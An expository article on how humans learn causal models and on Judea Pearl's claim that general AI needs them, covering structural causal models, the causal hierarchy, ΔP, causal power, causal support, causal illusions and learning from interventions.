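# Causal model learning in humans and its role in artificial general intelligence

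## What a causal model is, and the claim that general intelligence needs one

A causal model represents which variables influence which, and how, so that one can work out what would happen if someone changed one of them from outside. People build such models from watching, from acting and from what they already know, and they use them to predict events, explain them and learn from mistakes. Cognitive scientists study how people do this. In computer science, Judea Pearl, who won the 2011 Turing Award for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning, holds that no machine can reach human-level intelligence without causal models. Such a machine is commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can handle about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones.

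### The pricing example

In the newspaper essay *AI Can't Reason Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) imagine a drugstore that hands its pricing to a machine-learning program called Charlie. The store's records show no correlation between past changes in the price of toothpaste and changes in sales, so Charlie recommends a higher price. A month later, sales of toothpaste, dental floss and cookies have dropped. The previous human manager had changed prices only when competitors did. Charlie raised the price when competitors had not, and customers who cared about price went elsewhere.

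The essay gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the competitor raises its price in a random half of all months, the old manager raised the shop's price in exactly those months, and sales fall only when the shop raises its price and the competitor does not. The records then contain only months in which both shops raised their prices and months in which neither did, and sales never fell in either. A better statistical method would not help, because the records contain no link between the shop's price rises and lost sales. But if Charlie raises the price every month, the shop will lose sales in the half of months when the competitor does not raise its own.

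### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and no loops. The shop's graph has three variables, C (the competitor raises its price), X (the shop raises its price) and Y (sales fall). Each equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Arrows run from C to X, because the manager watched the competitor, and from both C and X to Y.

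A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, including the unobserved factors that affect it. For the shop under its old manager:

C ← U, where U is a fair coin flip
X ← C
Y ← X × (1 − C)

U stands for whatever influences the competitor, perhaps wholesale costs, which the model leaves unexplained. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses a formal definition in which a structural causal model has four parts: the background variables, the variables the model explains, a function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the chance in the model comes from the background variables, so fixing the value of U determines everything else.

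The equations use an arrow instead of an equals sign to show the direction of causation. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, traces the problem to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in the 1920s wrote the severity of a symptom as a multiple of the severity of a disease, plus other factors. Algebra allows that equation to be rearranged to solve for the disease, which could seem to mean that symptoms cause disease. Wright therefore drew a diagram beside the equation, with arrows from causes to effects. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out an influence, whereas an arrow only allows for an influence that the data may later show to be negligible. The shop's graph has no arrow from X to C, which assumes that the competitor does not respond to the shop's price.

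C is a confounder, a common cause of two other variables. Here it hides a real effect, whereas confounders are usually a problem because they make two variables correlate when neither causes the other.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. In the model, a constant replaces the variable's equation. For do(X = 1), X ← 1 replaces X ← C, and the other two equations stay the same. Y then equals 1 − C, and sales fall with probability one half. The method is practical because the rest of the model doesn't have to be reworked. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie give the example of early humans planning a mammoth hunt, who can change eight hunters to nine in their mental model and reconsider their chances without rethinking the wind and weather.

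People distinguish seeing from doing in everyday life. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person who sees the lights on in a house infers that someone is home, but would not infer this from lights they had just switched on themselves.

The effect of an intervention also follows from a formula, the truncated factorisation. If a graph leaves out no common causes, the probability of any full set of observations is a product with one factor per variable, each factor being the probability of that variable given its direct causes (its "parents", pa). For the shop this is P(c) × P(x | c) × P(y | x, c). An intervention on X removes the factor for X and keeps the others:

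P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over every variable Vᵢ except X, with X held at x

The shop's version is P(c, y | do(X = 1)) = P(c) × P(y | X = 1, c). The chance of lost sales is the sum over the two cases for the competitor, ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.

Every factor on the right is an ordinary conditional probability from before the intervention, so someone with the correct graph can predict the effect of an action from passive records, without having tried it. In Charlie's case, however, the records are not enough to estimate one of the factors, the chance of losing sales when the shop raises its price alone, because the old manager never did that. That probability has to come from knowledge of how shoppers behave or from an experiment.

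The data would have been more useful if the manager had broken the rule in one month out of ten, regardless of what the competitor was doing. Sales would then have fallen after 10 percent of the shop's price rises, still far from the true figure of 50 percent. But anyone reading the records could now see that sales held after every rise the competitor matched and fell after every rise it did not. Weighting those two results by how often the competitor does and does not raise its price gives the correct figure of 50 percent.

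That repair requires a record of the competitor's prices, without which even the correct graph may not be enough. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with the same graph, the same hidden confounder and the same observed frequencies. Setting the cause by intervention produces the effect with probability 1/8 in one model and 5/8 in the other. As in Charlie's case, the models differ only in what happens under combinations of circumstances that never arise until somebody intervenes.

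### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. Association, written P(y | x), is about which things occur together. For example, sales never fell in months when the shop raised its price. Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), is about what happens if someone acts, such as how often sales will fall if Charlie raises the price, which is half the time. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. If Charlie raised the price in March and sales fell, we could ask whether sales would have held had the price stayed the same.

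A structural causal model answers that in three steps.

1. Infer the hidden facts. Sales fall only when the competitor stays put, so in March C was 0.
2. Change the action. Replace X ← 1 with X ← 0, and leave C at the value just inferred.
3. Predict again. Y = 0 × (1 − 0) = 0.

Had the shop not raised its price, sales would have held. The answer is certain, where the intervention question got only a half, because the first step draws on what happened in March itself. Suppose that in April Charlie raised the price and sales held. The same steps then show that the competitor must have raised too, and that the April rise did no harm. (The first step has to run on the model in which Charlie sets the price. Under the old manager's equation a lone rise could not occur at all.)

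The second step is easy to get wrong because it means changing one fact while keeping others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a small barn fire that a sprinkler puts out. To judge whether the barn would have burned without the sprinkler, one has to keep the fire in the imagined scene. Someone who only saw that the sprinkler stayed off, however, could reasonably conclude that there had been no fire. According to the encyclopedia, people distinguish these two inferences as the theory requires.

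A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse is not true, and the levels can give very different impressions of the same thing. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary disease that a quarter of patients naturally resist. A drug helps the resistant patients and kills the others. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients who have it. Of the patients who took the drug, 74 percent survived, compared with 32 percent of those who did not. If everyone took the drug, 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if no one did. Of the untreated patients who died, about 2 percent would have lived had they taken it. The drug's good record was accurate, but it reflected the fact that doctors mostly gave the drug to the people it helped. Treating everyone on the basis of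 that record would have caused many more deaths.

### Why the same observations fit different graphs

Charlie's records also fit another explanation. Suppose the old manager set prices by flipping a coin and the competitor copied the shop. The arrow between the two prices now runs from X to C. The records would be the same, with both shops raising prices in half of the months, neither raising them in the other half, and sales always holding. But here Charlie can raise the price without losing sales, because the competitor will follow and customers will have nowhere cheaper to go. The two graphs therefore fit the same records but lead to opposite conclusions about whether Charlie should raise the price next month.

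More data would not distinguish them. Bareinboim and colleagues give a general case with two chains of three variables, X → Z → Y and Y → Z → X. In both chains, X gives no further information about Y once Z is known, and the two chains can produce the same frequency for every combination of values. If each variable copies the one before it with an error one time in ten, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain and 0.5 in the second, where X has no influence on Y.

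Experiments can settle this kind of question but can leave open what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment. Suppose that half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients in a drug trial survive. The treatment might do nothing, or it might save every patient who would otherwise have died and kill every patient who would otherwise have lived. The trial would give the same result in both cases, however many people enrolled. But a treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, whereas in the second the treatment caused the death.

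Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are the norm. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of the facts at one level does not settle all the questions at the level above, because some other model agrees on all the lower facts and disagrees on a higher one. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. They find no exceptions at all for the step from association to intervention. They quote an older slogan, "no causes-in, no causes-out", to express that answering a question at a given level requires knowledge from that level or a higher one.

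The theorem limits what a given kind of data can settle, but it doesn't limit any kind of machine. A learner can get round it by adding assumptions, such as a graph. The whole field works this way. The survey *Causal Inference* (2025) defines its subject as the science of the consequences of interventions, which needs assumptions beyond those of associational analysis. Under fairly mild assumptions, some methods can even recover parts of the graph from observations. A learner can also collect data from a higher level by acting. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves place supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a program fits patterns in a fixed body of data, at the level of association. They place reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from the results of its own actions, at the level of intervention.

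### Pearl's claim about machines

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) uses the hierarchy to argue that machine learning systems of the time cannot reason about interventions or about what might have been, and so "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI", an older term for human-level AI. The argument has three premises: learning machines work almost entirely by association, association alone cannot answer questions at the higher levels, and human-level intelligence requires answers to those questions.

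The second premise is more secure because the hierarchy theorem supports it. The first is a factual claim about the systems of 2018, and reinforcement learning did not clearly fit it even then. Pearl accepted that planning programs gain interventional knowledge by trying out possible actions, much as a child does in play. He was criticising only systems that optimise some property of their observed data without reference to the world outside the data. For such systems, he argued, neither more data nor a cleverer objective makes any difference. He later revised his view of language models.

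Pearl supported the third premise mostly with history. He argued that people took over the planet because they could hold a model of their surroundings in mind, alter it in imagination and ask "what if?". Eagles evolved superb eyes over millions of years, while humans built telescopes in about a thousand. He also borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Babylonian astronomers made better predictions than the Greeks using what amounted to a black box, but the Greeks, who wildly imagined fire-filled tubes and a hemispherical earth riding on turtles, went on to measure the radius of the earth. These stories about how fast discovery can go are suggestive but hardly a proof. Pearl and Mackenzie concede in *The Book of Why* that one can prove mathematically that the three levels differ, but not that the third level set off the human revolutions in farming and science.

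In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) put the claim more carefully. In his view, understanding cause and effect is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. The limits on learning without a model do not apply to prediction, diagnosis and recognition, where interventions and counterfactuals play a secondary part. A causal model also depends on its assumed structure. If the true structure is different but fits the data equally well, the model can produce large errors, as it would if Charlie had the arrow between the two prices the wrong way round.

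The most ambitious part of the claim concerns the counterfactual level. Pearl and Mackenzie write that machines need to reach it to deal in "responsibility, credit, blame and self-improvement". Their example is a self-driving car that has hit a drunken pedestrian. If the car had a model in which liquor impairs judgment and impaired judgment makes people move erratically, it could work out what would have happened had it not honked. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl added that robots without our intuitions about cause and effect could not say "I should have done better". He forecast that the first sign of progress would be soccer-playing robots telling one another "You should have passed me the ball", and that the next would be better soccer. He had no such team to point to, and robots might learn to talk this way without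 playing any better.

So the claim bundles together three requirements, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the others.

The agent must contain a causal model, meaning information that determines what would happen under interventions, whether or not anyone would recognise that information as a graph. The mathematical theorems on agents address this requirement.

The agent must also use the model, and good behaviour alone does not show that it does. The old manager never lost a sale by following the rule of raising the price whenever the competitor did. A rule for choosing an action from what one observes is called a policy, and a new employee could follow this one perfectly without knowing why it worked. If a second competitor opened across the street and kept its prices low, someone with the causal model could add one variable, change one equation and see that matching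 the first competitor was no longer safe, whereas someone with only the rule would have to lose customers to find that out.

Finally, the agent must apply the model to its own conduct, treating its last decision as a variable that could have had a different value. An agent could foresee the effects of everyone else's actions without ever doing this. Charlie would have to look back at the bad month, work out that the competitor had not changed its price, and conclude that the price rise was the mistake. But a simpler program that tried both prices and recorded the results alongside the competitor's price would eventually also discover that unmatched rises lose sales. To set next month's price, Charlie only needs to know what will happen if it acts, which is a question about intervention. The hierarchy theorem shows that such a record cannot answer every counterfactual question, but not that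 an agent has to answer counterfactual questions to improve.

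## Learning causes from how often events occur together

The smallest causal model has a single arrow from one kind of event to another, and it is not obvious how people learn even that much. In 1739 the philosopher David Hume argued that nobody observes causation itself. People repeatedly see one event follow another and conclude that the first produced the second. *Structure and strength in causal induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2005) begins with a case from 1798. Sixteen people had caught a contagious fever, and the physician James Currie doused seven of them with cold water. All seven recovered, while two of the other nine died. Statistical tests for such data would not exist for another century, but the result encouraged Currie to treat hundreds more patients the same way.

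Psychologists want to know what calculation, if any, takes people from counts like these to a belief about a cause. In a typical experiment they show participants the records of some mice, half of them injected with a chemical, and ask how strongly the chemical causes a certain gene to switch on. Suppose the records look like this:

| | Gene on | Gene off |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | 6 | 2 |
| Not injected | 4 | 4 |

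### Association by prediction error

One possibility is that people learn an association and nothing more. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how animals learn that a signal, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as a shock. In its simplest form, each signal present on a trial changes its strength V by

ΔV = α × (λ − ΣV)

Here λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, ΣV is the total strength of the signals present, and α is a small learning rate. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the animal expected.

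The mouse example has two signals, the injection and an unchanging background that represents everything else. Both signals' strengths start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the first record shows an injected mouse with the gene on, the error is 1 and both strengths rise to 0.1. If the second record shows the same, the prediction is 0.2, the error is 0.8, and both strengths rise to 0.18. Records with the gene off lower the strengths. After many passes through the sixteen records, the errors cancel out only when the background strength is near 0.5 and the injection strength is near 0.25, which add up to the 0.75 seen in injected mice.

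That 0.25 is simply the difference between the two rows of the table. H. M. Jenkins and W. C. Ward had proposed this difference in 1965 as a measure of how far one event depends on another:

ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause) = 6/8 − 4/8 = 0.25

The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains why judgements change quickly at first and then level off as the prediction errors shrink. It also accounts for blocking. If a light already predicts a shock perfectly and a tone is then added, there is no error left, so the tone gains no strength. From the 1980s, David Shanks, Anthony Dickinson and others argued that human judgements about causes arise in the same way. If so, people would not need a causal model to make them, and their knowledge would stay at the level of association.

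An experiment that Michael Waldmann published in 2000 counts against this. As Holyoak and Cheng (2011) describe in *Causal Learning and Inference as a Rational Process*, Waldmann showed two groups the same cues followed by the same outcomes, but led one group to see the cues as causes of the outcome and the other to see them as its effects. Both groups first learned that one cue predicted the outcome, then saw a second cue always appear with the first. The cause group rated the second cue as much less predictive than the first, an effect called blocking, while the effect group rated the two equally. This difference makes sense because two causes compete to explain an outcome, whereas two symptoms of a disease do not. But a rule that uses only the cues and the outcomes that follow them should produce the same ratings in both groups.

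### Causal power

ΔP is also misleading when the effect is already common. If the gene is on in every uninjected mouse, the chemical cannot raise the proportion any further, so ΔP is 0 no matter how potent the chemical is. An experimenter would call this a ceiling effect and draw no conclusion about the chemical. ΔP would also be 0 if the gene were off in all sixteen mice, but that result would be evidence that the chemical doesn't work, because the gene stayed off in all eight injected mice.

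In 1997 Patricia Cheng proposed that people estimate something else, the probability that the cause would produce the effect if no other cause were at work. Cheng called this causal power. Nobody can read it off a table directly, so the learner has to bring some assumptions:

- The candidate cause and the background causes influence the effect independently.
- Background causes can produce the effect but not prevent it.
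- A cause's power does not depend on how often the cause occurs.
- The effect never happens without a cause.

The candidate must also occur independently of the other causes, so that there is no confounder.

The formula follows in a few lines. Let w₀ be the probability that the background produces the effect, and w₁ the probability that the candidate does. Without the candidate, the effect occurs with probability w₀. With it, the effect fails to occur only if both causes fail, so it occurs with probability 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁), or w₀ + w₁ − w₀w₁. Subtracting w₀ gives ΔP = w₁(1 − w₀), and therefore

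power = ΔP / (1 − P(effect | no cause)) = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5

About four of the eight injected mice would have had the gene on anyway. The chemical switched it on in two of the other four. For a cause that prevents an effect, similar reasoning gives −ΔP / P(effect | no cause).

ΔP and causal power can differ widely, as an example from Griffiths and Tenenbaum shows. In one experiment, a chemical raises the number of mice with a gene turned on from 30 of 60 to 36 of 60. In another, it raises the number from 54 of 60 to all 60. ΔP is 0.1 in both experiments. Causal power is 0.2 in the first, where the chemical turns the gene on in 6 of the 30 mice that would otherwise have had it off, and 1 in the second, where it does so in all 6.

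Causal power therefore describes what would happen if the cause were changed, and a learner can estimate it reliably from frequencies only if the assumptions hold. Charlie's records violate the last assumption, because the old manager raised the shop's price only when the competitor did. *How multiple causes combine* gives a smaller example. If an effect occurs when X and Y are both present but not when Y is present alone, the learner can attribute it to X. Without cases of Y alone, the learner cannot tell which of the two caused it.

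People's ratings do follow the formula in one way that ΔP does not predict. When ΔP is constant, power rises with the base rate (how often the effect occurs without the cause) for causes that produce an effect, and falls for causes that prevent one. Holyoak and Cheng cite several studies in which ratings showed this asymmetry.

### Causal support and the amount of data

Currie's figures give cold water a preventive power of 1, the highest possible, based on seven treated patients and two deaths. Neither power nor ΔP depends on how many cases the percentages are based on. Griffiths and Tenenbaum argue that this is because both measure causal strength, meaning how strongly a cause produces its effect, and assume that the link exists. People often want to know the causal structure, meaning whether there is a link at all.

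The measure called causal support compares two graphs. The background can cause the effect in both graphs, but only one has an arrow from the candidate cause to the effect.

support = log [ P(data | graph with the link) / P(data | graph without it) ]

The graphs do not specify the strengths, so the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely. In the simplest case, a doctor treats one patient, the patient recovers, and there are no untreated patients for comparison. Without the link, the chance of recovery is w₀, which averages ½. With the link, it is w₀ + w₁ − w₀w₁, which averages ½ + ½ − ¼ = ¾. The recovery is 1.5 times as probable if the link exists, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41. This is weak evidence for the link, but ΔP and power cannot be computed without untreated patients.

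The same averaging for the table of mice gives a support of 0.37, so the data are about one and a half times as probable with the link as without it. If the counts were ten times larger (60 of 80 against 40 of 80), ΔP would still be 0.25 and power still 0.5, but support would rise to 4.4, meaning the data would be about eighty times as probable with the link. When the cause makes no difference, more data lowers support.

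To see whether people think this way, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 20 people at MIT to rank cards showing study results by how likely it was that the chemical worked. Among studies with a ΔP of 0.5, 17 of the 20 ranked the larger ones higher. Among studies in which the gene never switched on, 16 ranked the larger ones lower. Another 20 people ranked cards based on the doctor's story. Support is 0 with no patients, 0.41 after one cure, 0.73 after three and 1.29 after twenty, then rises to 23.32 when twenty untreated patients all stay ill. Fifteen people produced exactly that order. An earlier experiment by Peter White had found that the total number of cases had no effect on ratings, perhaps because people could give two studies the same rating but not the same rank.

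### Fitting the measures to people's ratings

Marc Buehner and Patricia Cheng's 1997 experiment is the best-known test of the measures. Participants saw sixteen cases one at a time, eight with the possible cause and eight without, and rated the cause. The 15 data sets covered every combination of base rate and ΔP in steps of 0.25, for causes that could produce the effect but not prevent it. At the same ΔP, ratings varied with the base rate, as causal power requires. But ratings also varied where causal power was constant. When ΔP was zero, ratings fell as the effect became rarer, even though causal power was also zero wherever it is defined.

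Causal support explains that last pattern. If the effect occurs in six of eight cases with or without the cause, only about two of the cases with the cause could reveal its influence, and the lack of any effect in those two could easily be chance. If the effect never occurs, all eight cases could have revealed an influence and none did, which is much stronger evidence that there is no link.

In 2000, Lober and Shanks reported results that fit causal power less well. When the effect always occurs with the cause, causal power is 1, whether the effect occurs in 21, 14, 7 or none of 28 cases without the cause. People's ratings changed across such sets, in line with ΔP. Griffiths and Tenenbaum reanalysed both experiments and ran one of their own with 108 Stanford students. They rescaled each measure to allow for how people use rating scales, then computed its correlation with the average ratings.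 They also included chi-squared, a standard test for whether two things are associated.

| Ratings | ΔP | Causal power | Causal support | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buehner and Cheng, cases shown one by one | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.968 | 0.889 |
| Lober and Shanks, written summaries | 0.980 | 0.581 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Stanford students, written summaries | 0.943 | 0.660 | 0.952 | 0.965 |

Causal support does well in every row of the table, but it clearly leads only in the first. In the third, chi-squared does slightly better, even though it does not distinguish a cause from its effect. A more telling result comes from the Stanford students, who compared three chemicals. Out of 100 mice, the number with the gene on rose from 0 to 40 with the first chemical, from 30 to 70 with the second and from 60 to 100 with the third. ΔP is the same for all three and power rises steadily, but students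 rated the middle chemical lowest. Of the measures in the table, only support and chi-squared are also lowest there.

Defenders of causal power reply that the experimenters asked a vague question. People who are asked how strongly a chemical "causes" a gene to switch on may report how sure they are that it has any effect. In 2003 Buehner, Cheng and Clifford instead asked how likely the cause would be to produce the effect in cases that did not already show it, and the answers came much closer to causal power. Griffiths and Tenenbaum accept this, since the new question is plainly about strength. To that extent the two measures correspond to different questions, and people seem able to answer both.

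Lu, Yuille, Cheng and colleagues (2008) extended the reply in *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning*. They asked 74 students to imagine 100 DNA strands with a gene turned off and estimate in how many a protein would turn it on. Answers were nearly the same whether students had seen 16 or 64 strands per group, as they should be for a question about strength. They then compared models that average over all plausible strengths instead of picking the single best estimate. Predictions from models in which causes act independently, as Cheng assumed, correlated 0.98 with the students' answers, compared with 0.76 or 0.77 for models in which the effects of causes add up, the assumption behind ΔP and Rescorla-Wagner.

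The averaging could also explain what Lober and Shanks found. When the effect is common without the cause, few cases are informative about the cause's power, so a wide range of strengths remains plausible and the average falls below the best estimate, toward ΔP. People can therefore assume that causes act independently and still give different ratings to two causes with a power of 1. This does not account for the 8 of the 74 students who consistently answered with ΔP.

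A 2007 meta-analysis by Perales and Shanks posed a broader challenge. It pooled 114 conditions from 17 experiments, and the rule that best matched people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.94, had no theory of causation behind it. The rule adds up the cases that support a link and subtracts those that count against it, with a separate weight for each cell of the table. Causal support fit worst. Lu and colleagues found that their models with independent causes did about as well on the same data (0.94 and 0.96), without the four adjustable weights. They also object that the meta-analysis left out the experiments with the clearest questions. When they applied the best-fitting rule to their own DNA data with its weights unchanged, its errors were more than twice as large as those of their models. A second 2007 meta-analysis, by Hattori and Oaksford, compared some forty rules and found that a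 different one fit best, which suggests that such rules describe particular collections of data better than they describe how people judge causes in general.

The plain formula for causal power does not describe people's ratings, but its assumption of independent causes has held up well, at least when the question is clear.

### A preference for few, strong causes

Causal support treats every strength as equally likely before the data come in. Lu and colleagues propose that people start out expecting causes to be few and strong. For a cause that produces an effect, they express this as a prior, a distribution of belief over the two strengths before seeing any data:

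P(w₀, w₁) ∝ e^(−α[w₀ + (1 − w₁)]) + e^(−α[(1 − w₀) + w₁])

The first term is largest when the candidate cause produces all of the effect and the background produces none, and the second is largest in the reverse case. Here α measures the strength of the preference, not a learning rate, and it was 5 throughout.

For a cause that prevents an effect, the corresponding prior is that the background produces the effect nearly every time, because otherwise there would be nothing to prevent. People should therefore expect an illness to be more common when a drug might prevent it than when the drug might cause it. Lu and colleagues tested this prediction on 81 volunteers. They described a drug trial with 100 randomly selected people and asked how many would have an invented illness called malosis before taking the drug. The average guess was 7.9 if the drug might cause malosis and 22.4 if it might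 prevent it. In a second experiment, with a different story and 115 students, the averages were 25.2 and 44.1. People might simply assume that nobody tests a preventive for something rare, which Lu and colleagues regard as the same expectation in other words.

The preference matters most when people judge whether a link exists. For this judgment, Lu and colleagues add the expectation that a new cause must be strong to be worth accepting. In one experiment, 107 students each saw a single set of results for a medicine that might cause headaches. Some saw small studies with a powerful effect, such as headaches in none of eight untreated patients and all eight treated patients. Others saw studies eight times as large with a weaker effect, such as headaches in none of 64 untreated patients and 16 of 64 treated patients. Average confidence in a link was 76.5 out of 100 for the small studies and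 51.3 for the large ones. Causal support ranked the four sets of results in roughly the wrong order (a correlation of −0.16, against 0.82 for the new model).

There is better evidence that people expect causes to be strong than that they expect them to be few. In an experiment with 30 conditions, the full model, which includes both expectations, correlated 0.92 with judgements about whether a link existed, compared with 0.70 for causal support. The expectation of a strong cause reached 0.90 by itself, though it had been tuned to the same data. For judgements of strength, a model with equal prior probabilities fit the meta-analysis slightly better than one that favoured few, strong causes.

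Such a preference could mislead people in a world with many weak causes. But it lets them learn quickly, because a handful of cases is enough to convince them when a cause is strong. It also affects their judgments less as they see more data.

### The illusion of causality

All of these accounts have trouble explaining people's judgments when no causal relationship exists. In a classic experiment by Alloy and Abramson, described in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory and the real world* (Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey, 2019), participants pressed a button and judged how much control it gave them over a green light. In conditions where the button had no effect, they still tended to believe they had some control, especially if the light came on often. Psychologists call this the illusion of causality, and some have since looked for it in language models.

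Causal illusions are stronger when the effect or the supposed cause is frequent, because the two then coincide more often. A headache remedy meets both conditions, since people take it often and most headaches pass anyway. According to *Causal illusions in the classroom*, the influence of a frequent effect persists when people see one case a day for 24 days, and even when the supposed cause makes the effect less likely. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* cites studies in which people with stronger illusions in laboratory tasks were more inclined to hold superstitious and pseudoscientific beliefs.

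The measured size of the illusion depends on the rating scale. Most studies use a scale from "no effect" to "definitely causes", on which any error or random answer counts as belief in a cause. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, showed people a light that did not affect whether a machine gave a shock. Half of the participants used the usual scale from 0 to 100, and the other half used one from −100 ("definitely prevents") to 100, with 0 as the correct answer on both.

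| How often the light was on and the shock occurred | Mean rating, 0 to 100 | Mean rating, −100 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both 75% of the time | 57 | 39 |
| Both 50% of the time | 43 | 17 |

The two-sided scale reduces the illusion by roughly a third in the first case and by more than half in the second, but the remaining illusion is a real error.

Reasonable caution might explain part of people's tendency to see a cause where there is none. When an effect is common, there are few chances to see a cause produce it and many to see a cause prevent it. A careful learner can therefore rule out prevention sooner than production, and will lean towards production for a while. In a simulation where the effect occurred 75 percent of the time with or without the cause, the models of Lu and colleagues still estimated the cause's strength as above zero after 40 cases. But when the effect occurs exactly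 half the time, with and without the cause, there are as many chances to see production as prevention, and a learner who started with no preference among strengths should settle on zero. In the second experiment by Ng and colleagues, a shock came half the time whether a light was on or off. People did not conclude that the light made no difference, although they estimated the frequencies almost correctly, at 53 percent with the light on and 47 percent with it off.

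The cell-by-cell rule from the 2007 meta-analysis comes closer here. It gives the most weight to cases in which cause and effect occur together (0.84) and the least to cases in which neither occurs (0.33). The two kinds of case that count against a link have weights of 0.58 and 0.39. If all four kinds of case are equally common, the evidence for a link adds up to 1.17 and the evidence against it to 0.97, so the rule gives a small positive rating when the correct rating is zero.

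Lovibond and colleagues have questioned whether the illusion is an error at all. ΔP measures a drug's effect only if the other causes of recovery are equally common in treated and untreated patients, and experimenters rarely tell participants that they are. A participant who assumes that doctors gave the drug to the sickest patients could reasonably conclude that it helped. Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025) tested this in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*. Their participants saw 48 patients, of whom 18 of 24 recovered with the drug and 18 of 24 without it. Half of the participants watched a coin toss determine who got the drug. They rated its effectiveness at 54.5 out of 100, and those who were told nothing about a coin toss rated it at 52.5. In a second experiment, participants in the coin group also had to identify the purpose of random assignment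 before they could continue. The ratings were 50.5 in the coin group and 48.0 in the other group.

The scale was one-sided, so these figures probably overstate the illusion, but that cannot explain why the coin made no difference. Participants who thought that treated patients had recovered for the same reasons as untreated ones did give the drug much lower ratings, although they may have chosen that explanation because they already doubted the drug. Barreiro and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which naming a specific alternative weakened the illusion, for instance by telling people that a modern diet already contains enough vitamins before asking what they would pay for a supplement. Telling people abstractly that the two groups are alike seems to weaken the illusion much less than naming another cause they can picture.

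People can still develop causal illusions when they run the test themselves. In studies where participants decided whether to give each patient the drug, those who gave it more often had stronger illusions that it worked, and they also saw fewer cases of what happened without it.

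## Learning causes by acting and watching what changes

A learner can find out more by acting on a system than by watching it, but only if the result of the action depends on which causal graph is correct. For example, a device might have three lights, A, B and C, that are normally off but occasionally all come on at the same moment. Three graphs fit this. In A → B → C, A sometimes comes on by itself and turns on B, which turns on C. In C → B → A, the influence runs the other way. In A ← B → C, B comes on by itself and turns on the other two. If the links never fail and work too fast for anyone to see the order, a person cannot learn which graph is correct just by watching.

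Now suppose the learner switches on one light by hand while the others are off. The light is on because of the learner and not because of its usual causes, so any other light that comes on must be an effect of it. (This ignores the small chance that another light comes on by itself at that very moment.)

| Graph | What happens if A is switched on | What happens if B is switched on |
|---|---|---|
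| A → B → C | B and C come on | C comes on |
| C → B → A | Nothing | A comes on |
| A ← B → C | Nothing | A and C come on |

Switching on B gives a different result under each graph, so a single test identifies the correct one. Switching on A can only confirm or rule out A → B → C, and if nothing happens, two graphs remain possible.

### Expected information gain

Researchers put a number on the value of a test by asking how much uncertainty it should remove. They usually measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a set of possible graphs m is

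H(M) = −∑ P(m) × log₂ P(m)

Three equally likely graphs have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The expected information gain of an intervention c is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it, with each possible outcome d weighted by its probability:

EIG(c) = H(M) − ∑ P(d | c) × H(M | d, c)

After switching on B, the learner knows the graph whatever happens, so the remaining entropy is 0 and the gain is the full 1.58 bits. Switching on A has a one in three chance of turning on B and C, which leaves no uncertainty, and a two in three chance of doing nothing, which leaves two equally likely graphs and 1 bit of uncertainty. The gain is 1.58 − ⅔ × 1 = 0.92 bits.

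Unreliable links make every test less informative. If each link works 80 percent of the time and each light has a 10 percent chance of coming on by itself, switching on B is worth 0.70 bits of information and switching on A is worth 0.37. The learner has to repeat tests, and the best next test depends on the results so far.

Learners also sometimes need to hold a variable off to tell two causal graphs apart. If one graph is A → B → C and the other adds a direct arrow from A to C, switching on A turns on all three variables in both graphs. But if the learner switches on A and holds B off, C comes on only if there is a direct arrow.

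The formula is easy to apply to three graphs, but nobody applies it in their head to all the graphs that even a few variables allow. Three variables allow 25 graphs, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281. A test can turn each variable on, turn it off or leave it free to vary, so there are also 27, 81 or 243 tests to compare, respectively.

### How well people choose and use tests

In an early study of the problem, *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003) examined how people learn by both observing and manipulating a system. They proposed that people test the graph they currently favour against the possibility that there are no links. Someone who believes in A → B → C would then switch on A, because two lights should respond instead of one, which helps if the links are unreliable. However, this is the weaker test for distinguishing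 among all three graphs.

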